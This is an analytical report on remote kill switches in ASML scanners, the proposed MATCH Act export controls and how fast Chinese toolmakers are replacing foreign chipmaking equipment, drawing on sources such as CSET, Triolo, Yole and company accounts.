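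Good engineers might also be able to undo a shutdown. If they needed ten weeks to get the scanners working again and then ran them at 70% for the remaining 198 weeks, the fabs would lose about 69 weeks of output, only 11% more than if they had just lost service. A switch adds a great deal only if the local engineers can maintain the tools but not reverse a shutdown. How likely that is depends on how the switch works, which ASML has not disclosed.

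A supplier cares about a shorter period than the buyer does. In the first 26 weeks of the steady decline, the fabs would lose 13 weeks of output from the loss of service alone, and all 26 if the supplier used a switch. For a government trying to stop an invasion, or a breakout from an AI agreement, doubling the early loss could be decisive. Over four years, though, the switch would add only 7% to the loss. It could therefore be very useful to the supplier while giving the buyer hardly any new reason to replace its tools.

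An end to servicing also tends to come with a warning. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give allied governments 150 days to bring their rules into line with Washington's, according to 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). Fabs could use that time to stock up on parts. The bill's definition of servicing includes repair, calibration, training, remote support, and software and firmware upgrades. A ban that broad would probably also leave the supplier unable to use its kill switch, since ASML's switch reportedly works through the servicing channel.

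### Preparing without replacing

A fab that fears a kill switch can stockpile parts, train its own engineers, seek contractual guarantees, limit the vendor's connections to its tools or buy from a second foreign vendor, rather than wait for a domestic scanner. These measures protect against different things, but the fab can begin most of them immediately, while developing a domestic scanner may take a decade.

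Spare parts and trained engineers move a fab toward the 70% case, and so make a switch more important relative to a service ban. Limiting the vendor's connections to the tools guards against the switch itself. If it works, the supplier can do no more to the installed tools than stop servicing them, and a fab with good engineers faces a loss of 62 weeks instead of 208. But in ordinary times, a vendor that can see less of a machine will take longer to diagnose its faults.

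A contractual guarantee is probably weakest for the customers who most fear a shutdown. A vendor can promise never to disable a customer's tools, but its government can order it to break the promise, and compensation would be hard to collect during a war. A guarantee might be stronger between allies, or in an agreement that specified who could order a shutdown and on what grounds.

Buying from a second foreign vendor helps if the two vendors' governments are unlikely to act together. It doesn't help with EUV tools, which only ASML sells. Chinese customers have tried something similar against American export controls. Industry sources told Allen that these customers were requiring foreign toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains and ship from outside the United States. This reduced the US government's hold over the fabs' equipment without any Chinese company having to make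 that equipment.

Fabs have also stockpiled whole machines. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" everything they had bought. Allen takes this to mean that many tools were still waiting to be installed. He thinks the stockpiling may have temporarily reduced demand for domestic machines, so the fear of losing foreign supply may have slowed replacement during that period.

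A government that at first wants only to keep its imported tools working may end up with part of a domestic industry. A company that learns to make spare lasers for ASML's scanners can sell the same lasers to a domestic scanner maker, and an engineer who has kept a foreign machine running knows things a domestic toolmaker would pay for. But this would take years, and the fear of losing service would have started it even if no one had known about a kill switch.

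### How strong the push was before the controls

Triolo disputes the claim, on which much of this view rests, that China "has always aggressively pursued self-reliance" in chips. In his view, Chinese fabs had to compete at the leading edge, so without American controls they would have kept avoiding inferior domestic tools. He says the October 2022 controls gave domestic toolmakers "rocket fuel" and put the industry on a timetable that its own engineers would previously have thought impractical and undesirable.

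His 2024 article describes the earlier policies as weak. It calls the 2015 roadmap a side study with "wildly unrealistic" goals, which Chinese chip companies largely ignored until 2023. Project 02 was slow to produce anything viable, and officials in Beijing came to worry that the Big Fund had put too little into toolmakers. Many companies probably did not believe that the United States could cut off every kind of chipmaking technology, so they saw little need to prepare.

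The Chinese government has called the roadmap non-binding, but Blaugher and colleagues report that observers generally treat it as semi-official because its targets were so specific and a vice premier endorsed it publicly. Blaugher and colleagues agree with Triolo that the roadmap's semiconductor targets rested on overly optimistic projections. CSET wrote in 2025 that China had long sought to make its chip industry self-sufficient and had stepped up its efforts after Made in China 2025 began, well before the main controls.

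The evidence about the fabs favors Triolo. CSET found in 2021 that Chinese toolmakers had struggled to find buyers willing to work with them while they refined their machines, which fits what CSIS reported about the years before 2022. Triolo relies heavily on unnamed industry sources, and both he and Allen have a policy to defend. Triolo is a strong critic of the controls, while Allen wants Washington to make China's efforts as expensive and complicated as possible. But they mostly describe different groups. Allen's evidence is strongest on the government, which had wanted domestic tools since 2006, and Triolo's is strongest on the fabs, which would have to buy those tools.

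The desire and ability that Allen distinguishes are connected. Toolmakers learn from machines running in real fabs, so a fab's desire for domestic tools eventually adds to the toolmaker's ability to make them. The government may already have been spending as much as the toolmakers could use before 2022, but the fabs could still have cooperated more, so a threat that frightened them could speed up replacement.

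If Triolo is right, news of a kill switch in, say, 2018 could have had a large effect. By May 2024, the fabs had already changed their minds about domestic tools. Triolo wrote earlier that year that the possibility of a complete cut-off was dominating the industry's thinking. So on his account too, the Bloomberg story probably added little in China, because American controls had already had most of the effect a kill switch might have had.

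Advanced lithography may be an exception. Triolo reports that SMIC does not currently need domestic scanners for the critical layers of its 7-nanometer chips because it has bought enough scanners from ASML. Local engineers might cope if ASML stopped servicing these machines, but proof that ASML could stop them remotely would reveal a new danger to SMIC's most valuable production. Because these are the tools China is least able to replace, the first effects would probably be more money and more trial orders for domestic scanners, with little change in the localization rate for some years.

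If Triolo is right, kill switches would have a larger effect in countries that have never faced export controls. Fabs there still trust foreign toolmakers much as Chinese fabs did before 2022. If an AI agreement required kill switches in every member's fabs, it could give many of them their first serious reason to doubt their suppliers. But few of these countries have China's money or toolmakers, so most would probably start by stocking spare parts, seeking contractual guarantees and adding a second vendor.

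## The case that controllable exports slow replacement more than bans do

If a kill switch leads a government to allow exports it would otherwise ban, domestic toolmakers get fewer customers than they would under a ban, and replacement may slow down. The strength of this effect depends on why fabs avoid unproven tools.

### How a fab tests an unproven tool

Before a fab relies on a new model of tool, its engineers have to qualify it by proving on a working line that it makes chips as well as the tool it would replace. They first run test wafers to check basic results, such as film thickness or line width. They then split batches of real product between the new tool and the old one, while keeping every other step the same. Several weeks later, they compare how many of the finished chips work. If the results match, the fab runs the new tool at low volume for months to see how often it drifts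 or breaks down. Companies that buy the chips may also have to approve the change.

Scanners are harder to swap than most tools. The layers of an advanced chip must line up within a few nanometers, and each scanner distorts the image slightly differently, so a new one has to match the distortions of the machines that print the other layers. Engineers also tailor the masks, the templates that hold the circuit pattern, to the optics of a particular type of scanner. A domestic scanner can therefore meet its specifications and still print bad chips in a fab that otherwise uses ASML machines.

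Triolo raised this difficulty when news broke in July 2026 that China had begun making immersion scanners. He cautioned that delivering a machine was not the same as qualifying it for continuous production, and said it was very difficult to build immersion scanners that are commercially viable and run day and night for a whole year (Liu, *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say*, South China Morning Post, 2026).

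A small difference in quality can cost a fab more than the entire price of a scanner. Suppose a scanner helps print 30,000 wafers a month, each worth $5,000 when finished. If a domestic model ruins 1% more of the chips, the fab loses $1.5 million a month, or $72 million over four years. @lithos_graphein values China's 350 or so immersion scanners at more than $25 billion, or about $71 million each, so this fab would save almost nothing even if the domestic scanner were free.

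This reluctance deprives domestic toolmakers of the production experience they need, while their foreign rivals keep improving. ASML spent two decades raising the yield and throughput of its DUV scanners, displacing Nikon and Canon, according to Sterling's July 2026 Reuters report, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

### What a ban changes

Under a ban, the fab has to choose between the domestic scanner and no additional scanner. Suppose each wafer in the example costs $3,500 to make. If the domestic scanner ruins 20% of the chips, the fab still makes $500 a wafer, or $15 million a month, before paying for the machine. No fab would accept that if it could buy from ASML, but it is much better than being unable to expand.

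Some Chinese fabs have reacted this way to American export controls. Caixin Global's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Tougher Curbs on Chipmaking Gear Exports to China* (2025) describes how the memory chipmaker YMTC responded to the controls by promoting domestic equipment and quickly testing prototypes for its production lines. If YMTC could still have bought American machines freely, it would have had less reason to use time on its lines for testing prototypes.

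How much difference a ban makes depends on how many machines domestic firms can build. Suppose Chinese fabs want 80 immersion scanners a year and domestic firms can make 20. A ban cannot give those firms more than 20 orders' worth of work. If nervous fabs place a quarter of their orders at home while ASML's scanners are still on sale, the domestic firms will be just as busy as under a ban. But a ban gives them more reason to expand, because they can count on buyers for 40 or 80 machines a year, whereas with ASML in the market they might build a larger factory and find that their customers have gone back to the better scanner.

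A domestic toolmaker only has to beat the best machine its customers can buy, so selling old foreign models holds it back less than selling new ones. But newer scanners also let Chinese fabs make more and better chips. A kill switch might make an exporting government more willing to sell these scanners, because the government could disable them in a crisis.

### Who makes this argument

ASML CEO Fouquet told Reuters in May 2026 that further restrictions would only push China to develop competing tools faster. He compared China to someone left in a desert without food and asked, "how long does it take you to make your own garden?" *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the interview. Fouquet also said that the DUV tools ASML sells to China use technology introduced in 2015, eight generations of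 chips ago. By his account, these tools leave China well behind, and a ban would give it a reason to stop depending on them.

*美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (快科技, 2026) reports that ASML has repeatedly called the export control bill now before Congress a bad idea that would speed up Chinese toolmaking. ASML would suffer most from a successful Chinese scanner maker, so it has good reason to think hard about what would create one. But it also expects about €9 billion of revenue from China in 2026, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill's controls could reduce its total revenue in 2028 by 10% (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). It would want to keep selling even if its sales had no effect on when a rival appeared, so its opposition to a ban is weak evidence that a ban would speed up replacement.

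Others without ASML's stake in the sales have reached similar conclusions. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, told Reuters that American controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". The analysts in Liu's article did not consider China's own machines the greatest threat to ASML. According to the article's subheading, ASML's dominance is not at risk "unless the US steps in".

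The engineer @lithos_graphein takes the argument furthest, arguing that allowing some immersion scanners into China would permanently keep out competitors and domestic start-ups, because control over the tool's specification matters more in advanced fabs than good technology does. The engineer's main example is Nikon's failure to get its scanners into those fabs. The engineer thinks Washington can wait, since the chips China makes with its current scanners will become obsolete. Ending service, in the engineer's view, would instead let the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna take over ASML's machines, copy them part by part and use their data to develop its own.

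Nikon's experience shows that a good scanner can fail to win customers when fabs prefer another supplier. It is weaker evidence that a supplier can be shut out permanently. Nikon still makes immersion scanners, and a Chinese firm with state money could also survive for years with few customers, although it would improve slowly. China's fabs also have a political reason to switch suppliers that Nikon's potential customers elsewhere lacked.

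Fouquet, van der Lugt and @lithos_graphein mainly compare a ban with an ordinary sale. Their argument applies to kill switches only if fabs would treat a scanner that ASML can disable much like one it cannot disable.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would largely ban sales of immersion DUV scanners, the tools at the center of this dispute. Members of both parties introduced it in the U.S. House and Senate in April 2026. The two versions are the Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and a revised House text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

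| Provision | Senate bill | Revised House bill |
|---|---|---|
| New immersion DUV scanners for China | Sellers need a licence, which the government would refuse | Sellers need a licence, which the government would normally refuse |
| Servicing of installed scanners | Vendors need a licence, which the government would refuse | Vendors need a licence |
| Time for allies to adopt similar rules | 150 days, with one extension of up to 90 | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
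| Expiry | None | After five years |

The House's revisions kept all the restrictions on immersion DUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Both versions exempt sales to existing foreign-owned factories in China. If an allied government did not adopt similar rules in time, Washington would apply its own to that country's tools, for example by restricting their American components.

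Under the Senate bill's servicing rules, ASML would probably have to leave the scanners to local engineers. Under the House bill, Washington could license ASML to keep servicing them and withdraw the licence later, a slow form of control over machines already in China. Continued servicing would also preserve the channel through which a kill switch would reportedly work. However, one of the House bill's reporting requirements could mean that officials should normally refuse servicing licences too.

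The Senate bill also covers other tools that China cannot yet make well enough or in sufficient numbers. A Chinese tool would be good enough only if advanced chipmakers outside the restricted countries were at least as willing to use it as the market leader's, given its cost, throughput, reliability and precision. For numbers to be sufficient, Chinese production would have to meet 75% of demand from all the restricted countries. The ban would therefore apply to the kinds of tool for which Chinese firms are weakest, while foreign competitors could keep selling the kinds for which Chinese firms are already strong. Supporters would say that a ban hurts China most where its firms are weakest, but that is also where Chinese toolmakers have the most to gain from losing their competitors.

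Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. Supporters wanted to add it to the final version of the annual defense bill. The House had approved its version of that bill in July while the Senate's was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). On 3 December, supporters won the backing of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He was the last lawmaker who had to agree, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). By then, negotiators had settled on the Senate's 150 days for allies but softened the servicing rule from an outright ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission.

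Five days later the outcome was less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the proposal was too broad and might have to wait until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was on his way to Washington to lobby against it.

### The case for a ban

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that foreign tools are already helping China make chips that the United States does not want it to have. According to Caixin Global, five leading toolmakers sold $38 billion of products and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Chinese purchases of ASML's NXT:1980i immersion scanner nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 and helped SMIC make advanced chips. Each scanner can add to China's production for many years after it is sold.

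FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, calls DUV lithography the most controllable chokepoint in China's AI supply chain. It says tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's lead sponsor, also wants to stop Chinese companies from evading controls through subsidiaries and front companies. He objects that allied companies can supply and service tools that American firms cannot (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026).

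Many supporters of the controls also expect China to replace foreign tools whatever Washington does. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation* promotes the committee's report "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must", which describes legal and illegal ways China is building its own chip industry. If foreign machines help that effort, continued sales do not delay replacement much. Some critics agree that China will succeed regardless. Liu Gang, a Chinese economist, told Global Times that the country would reach its goal "with or without external blockades".

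Ricketts argues that a ban would slow the domestic industry, 葉 reports. It could do so by cutting off parts, since both versions of the bill would block foreign supplies to Chinese toolmakers as well as to advanced fabs. A Chinese scanner company might then gain customers but lose components. A shortage of scanners could also hurt Chinese firms that make other tools, because a fab that cannot get scanners may not be built, and so would not buy Chinese etchers and cleaning machines. A ban could therefore speed up replacement in lithography while slowing it elsewhere.

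Even if a ban speeds up replacement, its supporters could still prefer it. Suppose Chinese fabs want 80 immersion scanners a year and, under a ban, domestic firms supply 5 in the first year, then 20, 40, 60 and 80. By the fifth year China can meet its own demand, but over the whole period its fabs have received 205 scanners instead of 400, and many of the 205 would have been worse than ASML's.

Whether that is a good trade depends on which years matter most. @lithos_graphein attributes the urgency in Washington partly to a belief that artificial general intelligence is an all-powerful weapon and very close. Someone who believes this may accept a Chinese rival to ASML in five years in return for fewer Chinese AI chips now, while someone who expects a longer contest will worry more about the rival. A reliable kill switch would weaken the case for a ban, because the supplier could sell all 400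 scanners and still stop them if it had to.

ChinaTalk also points out that no future president could lift a ban alone if it were written into law. A Chinese toolmaker deciding whether to build a new factory would find that more reassuring than a ban Washington might trade away at the next summit. The House's five-year limit reduces this advantage, but five years without ASML might be long enough for a toolmaker to get its scanners qualified in several fabs.

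### When controllable exports would not slow replacement

Controllable exports cannot hold back domestic toolmakers if fabs refuse to buy the imported tools. Van der Lugt told Sterling that Chinese firms already doubt that Dutch technology will be available in the long run. Sterling adds that they may accept a weaker domestic machine because Washington could later block the sale or servicing of foreign ones. A kill switch would give them a similar, perhaps stronger, reason to buy domestic machines.

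Domestic toolmakers could be fully occupied even if only some fabs refused foreign tools. In the example above, a quarter of the fabs' orders was enough. China's first domestic immersion scanners were reportedly due to go to large Chinese chipmakers while ASML was still selling older immersion models in the country, so domestic scanners had customers even when foreign ones were available. But those chipmakers may have been reacting to earlier bans or to the threat of the MATCH Act, so their orders do not show how fabs would behave if they could rely on buying good scanners with a switch.

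The Chinese government could also require fabs to buy domestic scanners even if foreign ones were available, in which case ASML would lose those orders with or without a ban. The reported rule that at least half the equipment for new production capacity must be Chinese is less strict, since a fab could meet it with domestic etchers and cleaning tools and keep buying foreign scanners. Controllable exports could still slow replacement in lithography under such a rule, especially if officials made exceptions for tools that Chinese firms could not yet make well.

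Nvidia's experience suggests that reopening a market may not bring customers back. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 chips Washington had approved for sale, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling them, according to Faisal. China has a better substitute for an Nvidia chip than for an immersion scanner, so fabs might resist similar pressure to give up ASML's machines. Even so, controllable exports would probably discourage domestic toolmaking more in a country that had never faced a ban than in one that had spent years preparing for another ban.

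The exporting government would also have to accept a switch in place of a ban, and neither version of the MATCH Act exempts tools that their makers can disable. Washington would need good evidence that a switch worked and that Chinese engineers could not undo it, but the same evidence would make the scanner less attractive to Chinese fabs. The bargain is most likely to work with a country that badly wants better scanners and has no plans that would give the supplier a reason to turn them off.

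## How far Chinese toolmakers have replaced foreign ones since 2019

Chinese toolmakers supplied roughly a quarter to a third of the equipment that fabs in China bought in 2025, depending on the estimate. In 2021 their share was probably below a tenth. Hardly any of the gain came in advanced lithography tools, the only kind reported to have a kill switch.

### Controls and Chinese policy since 2019

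In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked ASML's licence to ship an EUV scanner to China. Washington began its main sanctions on Huawei that May. According to *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026), President Xi Jinping then visited the county where the Red Army began its retreat in 1934 and declared that China was starting "a new long march". 박 interprets this as a long effort to depend less on foreign suppliers for chips and other core industries.

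Restrictions and Chinese countermeasures then followed each other closely.

| Year | Restrictions on China | Chinese funding and purchase rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Dutch block ASML's EUV licence; Washington sanctions Huawei | The Big Fund starts its second phase |
| 2020–22 | Washington puts SMIC on the Entity List (December 2020) and restricts American tools, parts and staff for advanced fabs (October 2022) | The second phase invests in toolmakers |
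| 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands restrict their own advanced tools; Washington tightens its rules | Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned lithography company, starts up in August |
| 2024 | The Dutch partly revoke an ASML licence for immersion scanners (January); Washington lists the Chinese toolmaker Hwatsing (December) | The Big Fund starts its third phase in May, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) |
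| 2025–26 | Congress debates the MATCH Act | Officials reportedly require fabs to buy half the tools for new capacity from Chinese firms, and aim for 70% at mature nodes by 2027 |

The state made most of its investments in toolmakers through the Big Fund's second phase, according to CSET, and Chinese industry analysts expect equipment, especially lithography, to remain a priority in the third. TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) cites a newspaper report that the authorities are preparing up to 500 billion yuan in further subsidies for chip manufacturing.

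The Chinese government has never published the 50% purchase rule, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply it, which tools they exempt, or whether they measure the 50% by number of machines or by spending. Sources told Commercial Times that by the end of 2025 the rule had become a condition for approving new production capacity. The 70% target is also second-hand, since TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026) takes it from the news site Newsswitch.

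Whether officials count spending or machines makes a big difference. The 2025 annual report of the etching firm AMEC (中微公司, 2026) cites figures from the research company Gartner that put etchers at about 22% of the world's spending on wafer-processing tools and deposition tools at about 23%. A fab with that mix of spending could buy all its etchers and deposition tools from Chinese firms and still reach only 45%. To get to 50%, it would also need Chinese cleaning, polishing or heating equipment. If officials count machines, the fab could reach 50% much sooner by buying cheap domestic tools.

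### Why the localization rates disagree

Estimates of the share of its equipment that China buys at home vary widely, so the apparent pace of progress depends on which ones are compared. For 2023, CSIS gave 9.6% and Bernstein Research 15%. For 2025, the market research firm Yole Group gave 23.2% in *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*, and the China Semiconductor Industry Association gave 35%. Most readers saw the association's figures in press reports, such as van Gerven's *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (2026). The consultancy Deloitte China also gave 35%, according to Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026).

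| Who counted | Rate | What the rate covers |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 9.6% in 2023 | Domestic share of the Chinese tool market |
| Bernstein Research | 15% in 2023 | Domestic share of the Chinese tool market |
| China Semiconductor Industry Association | 25% in 2024, 35% in 2025 | "Domestically manufactured" equipment used in China; press reports give no method |
| Deloitte China | 35% in 2025 | Chinese-made tools in a market of $55.9 billion |
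| Yole | 8% in 2021, 23.2% in 2025, 39% projected for 2030 | Equipment from domestic suppliers; the public summary does not define the rate |
| CSET | For example, under 3% of etching and cleaning tools in 2019, almost 9% in 2024 | Chinese firms' share of sales worldwide |

Price could explain much of the gap between 35% and 23%. If 35 of every 100 tools that fabs buy are Chinese, and each costs half as much as a foreign one, Chinese firms receive only 21% of the money.

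Estimates also depend on which tools are counted. CSET found that Chinese companies hold almost 70% of the world market for one simple class of chip-testing equipment, so a count that includes testing will be higher than one limited to wafer processing. "Domestically manufactured" might also include tools that foreign companies assemble in China. And a fab may order a machine one year, receive it the next and put it into production the year after, so careful analysts could count it in any of those three years.

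CSET's figures look low because they are shares of the world market, not the Chinese one. If China buys 40% of the world's etching and cleaning tools and Chinese firms sell only at home, a 9% share of the world market would be 22.5% of the Chinese market, which is close to Yole's overall rate.

Company accounts are a rough check on the higher figures. NAURA, AMEC and Piotech, three of the leading Chinese toolmakers, had combined revenue of about 58 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in 2025. That is 14 or 15% of Deloitte's $55.9 billion figure for the market, and it overstates their share because some of the revenue came from spare parts and equipment for making LEDs. Other Chinese firms would have to sell about $5 billion of tools to bring the total to Yole's 23.2%, and more than $11 billion to bring it to 35%. Some of those firms, such as Huawei's equipment affiliates, publish no accounts,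 so 35% can't be ruled out, but Yole's estimate is more plausible as a share of spending.

The two 35% figures for 2025 and the 35% in the CSIS article by Shivakumar and colleagues may also come from a single source, so their agreement adds little support. For judging the pace of replacement, one source's series is safer than figures combined from several. Yole's series shows the rate almost tripling in four years, an average gain of 3.8 percentage points a year, and Yole expects slightly slower gains of about 3.2 points a year from 2025 to 2030. Combining CSIS's 9.6% for 2023 with the association's 35% for 2025 would instead suggest that the rate almost quadrupled in two years.

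### Etching and deposition against lithography

All the sources agree on the order in which Chinese firms are catching up. TrendForce, citing the association's figures, puts the domestic share above 40% in etching and thin-film deposition, at 25% in metrology (measurement and inspection) and at 18% in lithography. It reports that since 2022 the share has risen by about 10 percentage points in metrology and 6 in lithography, while van Gerven reports a rise of 6 points in metrology and about 10 in lithography.

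CSET found that Chinese firms' worldwide share of deposition tools rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024. NAURA's share rose from 1% to 10% in physical vapor deposition, which coats wafers with vaporized metal. Chinese firms still had less than 1% in atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips. They made practically no gain in lithography. Even in i-line scanners, an old type that prints with longer-wavelength light, SMEE had only 4%.

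The 18% figure for lithography is hard to accept as a share of spending. ASML alone expects to earn about €9 billion in this market in 2026, so Chinese firms would need sales of about €2 billion a year to hold 18% of it. TrendForce mentions 421 orders that state-backed bodies placed for domestic lithography tools and components in 2025, but these totaled only 850 million yuan (about $120 million), or some $280,000 per order. The total is less than the price of two ASML immersion scanners at @lithos_graphein's valuation. The association probably counted machines, including inexpensive ones for packaging and older chips, rather than measuring spending. Yole's figure of less than 5% is a better guide to what fabs spend.

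NAURA made more than 60% of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometer lines, according to TrendForce, and Piotech's share of one type of deposition tool at YMTC has risen from 15% to 30%. Newsswitch suggests that Chinese fabs now often finish validating a domestic tool within about a year, faster than they validate foreign ones. If so, fabs are giving domestic tools production time that they used to reserve for established suppliers.

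AMEC says it has sold its etchers in volume to overseas lines that make 3-nanometer chips, though it has an obvious interest in advertising such sales. Those customers face no Chinese purchase rule and no threat of losing American tools, so they presumably bought AMEC's machines because they work. At least part of China's progress in etching would probably have happened without any fear of a cut-off.

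### What the toolmakers earn

Sales at the leading Chinese toolmakers are growing much faster than their profits.

| Company | Main tools | Revenue in 2025 | Growth on 2024 | Net profit | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAURA | Deposition, etching, furnaces | 39.4 billion yuan | 31% | 5.5 billion yuan | 14% |
| AMEC | Etching | 12.4 billion yuan | 37% | 2.1 billion yuan | 17% |
| Piotech | Deposition | 6.5 billion yuan | 59% | 0.9 billion yuan | 14% |

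NAURA's net profit fell by almost 2% in 2025 even though its sales rose by nearly a third, according to the brokerage analysts 吕 and 王 (2026). In the first half of 2026, its revenue rose by 24.9% to 20.2 billion yuan but its profit rose by only 5%, according to the company's *2026年半年度报告摘要* (北方华创 [NAURA], 2026). The same document shows that the state-owned shareholders among its largest hold about 48% of the company, including about 5% held by the first two phases of the Big Fund.

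AMEC has put much of its growth into research. Its research spending rose from 20% of revenue in 2023 to 30% in 2025. Based on its reported sales, that spending tripled to about 3.7 billion yuan. Over the same period, its profit before one-off items fell from 19% of revenue to 12.5%.

Piotech's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its tools, fell by 6.7 points to 35% in 2025 before recovering to about 42% in early 2026, according to a broker's note by 王. By comparison, Applied Materials (2026) reported a gross margin of 50.3% on revenue of $9.12 billion in the quarter to July 2026, which means it sold more in three months than NAURA did in all of 2025. *收入/订单延续高增，26Q1 盈利水平大幅提升* (2026), another broker's note, puts Piotech's unfilled orders at the end of 2025 at 11 billion yuan, more than a year and a half of sales.

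These thin margins suggest that Chinese toolmakers still compete hard, with foreign suppliers at mature nodes and with each other, and that new tools cost a lot to debug in customers' fabs. Piotech's newest products for advanced chips made up much of its growth in the year its margin fell. The margins are also evidence against the idea that export controls simply gave Chinese toolmakers a captive market, because a firm whose customers cannot buy elsewhere can usually raise its prices.

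### The first domestic immersion scanners

On 27 July 2026 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory chipmaker CXMT. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna. Aishengna has taken in engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei's network of toolmakers. Yuliangsheng had begun testing a prototype in 2025.

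A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that fabs were testing them for 28-nanometer production. If that is right, the company met its target for the year by July. But the source who spoke to Reuters said the scanner needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Sterling, and Aishengna's planned output for 2027 is less than a sixth of that. The 25 machines due by the end of 2027 would add about 7% to China's installed base of roughly 350. At 20 a year, Aishengna would need more than 17 years to build 350 scanners, and longer to match the production of the existing machines if its own are slower. 박 reports that Bank of America calculated ASML would lose about 2.4% of its revenue if Chinese customers bought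 all of Aishengna's 2027 output instead of ASML's tools.

Aishengna had disclosed nothing about its operations when the news came out, so outsiders could not judge the scanner's speed, precision or reliability. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) argues that five machines spread across several chipmakers are still at the development stage, and that China has not yet matched immersion scanners from the late 2000s.

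Even with a working domestic scanner, Chinese fabs would still depend on foreign chemicals. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers hold under 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion scanners use. It also gives 2038 as the date for a viable domestic scanner that can make 7-nanometer chips.

*'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, pointed out that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted in June that China would not make immersion scanners on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Whether the news refutes that forecast depends on what counts as commercial scale. Five scanners under test do not refute it, but 20 machines printing chips day and night in 2027 would come close. Still, anyone who expected no domestic immersion scanner in a Chinese fab this decade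 was wrong.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese laboratory had built a prototype EUV scanner with help from former ASML engineers. According to TrendForce, the builders used components from older ASML machines. The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Gilli and colleagues doubt that copying can get China much further. An EUV scanner has over 100,000 components, or about 700,000 counting the parts inside each subsystem, and some 5,000 companies supply them. Each component gives off heat or vibration that can push its neighbors out of tolerance. ASML's engineers learned to manage this through decades of failures, and many of their procedures have never been written down. Taking a scanner apart shows how its parts are arranged, but not how the engineers got it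 to run for months without drifting.

The scanner would then need materials and equipment that other companies have tuned to ASML's machines. A few Japanese firms make most of the photoresist, Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the equipment that applies and develops it, and two or three companies make the blank plates for the masks. A fab would also need people to maintain the scanner. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers at its customers' sites, each of whom trains for close to a year before working on a machine alone. Gilli and colleagues mention one who prevented a stoppage after feeling a slight warp in a cooling hose.

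Gilli and colleagues' argument is persuasive about a copy that performs as well as ASML's scanner, which is what a commercial chipmaker needs. A government may settle for much less. A scanner that printed slowly and broke down every week could still make some advanced chips for military use or AI if the state paid for the waste. They think China's best option is to move directly to other sources of EUV light, such as particle accelerators, because ASML's experience would be less of an advantage with them. These sources are still experimental.

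### What the timing shows

Some of the growth of Chinese toolmakers came at about the time one would expect if the controls had caused it. Chinese companies' share of the world market for polishing tools, which flatten wafers between layers, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 rules. Piotech gained nearly all its share of the world market for chemical vapor deposition tools in 2023 and 2024. CSET concludes that the controls almost certainly contributed to higher demand for Chinese tools.

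The controls may have contributed less to the jump in polishing tools than its timing suggests. Almost all of the jump came from one company, Hwatsing. Qualifying a tool takes months, so some of Hwatsing's sales in 2023 must have gone to customers who had begun testing its machines before October 2022.

NAURA's record fits a steady expansion better than a sudden break. Its revenue grew by 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024, according to 周 and 李 (2026), in *平台化半导体设备龙头，受益于下游资本开支扩张&国产化率提升*, then by 31% in 2025 and 25% in the first half of 2026. Its growth rate fell as the controls tightened, but the company added about 7 billion yuan of sales in 2023, 8 billion in 2024 and 9 billion in 2025. These figures can be read as slowing growth or as growing momentum, and they don't show what NAURA would have sold without the controls.

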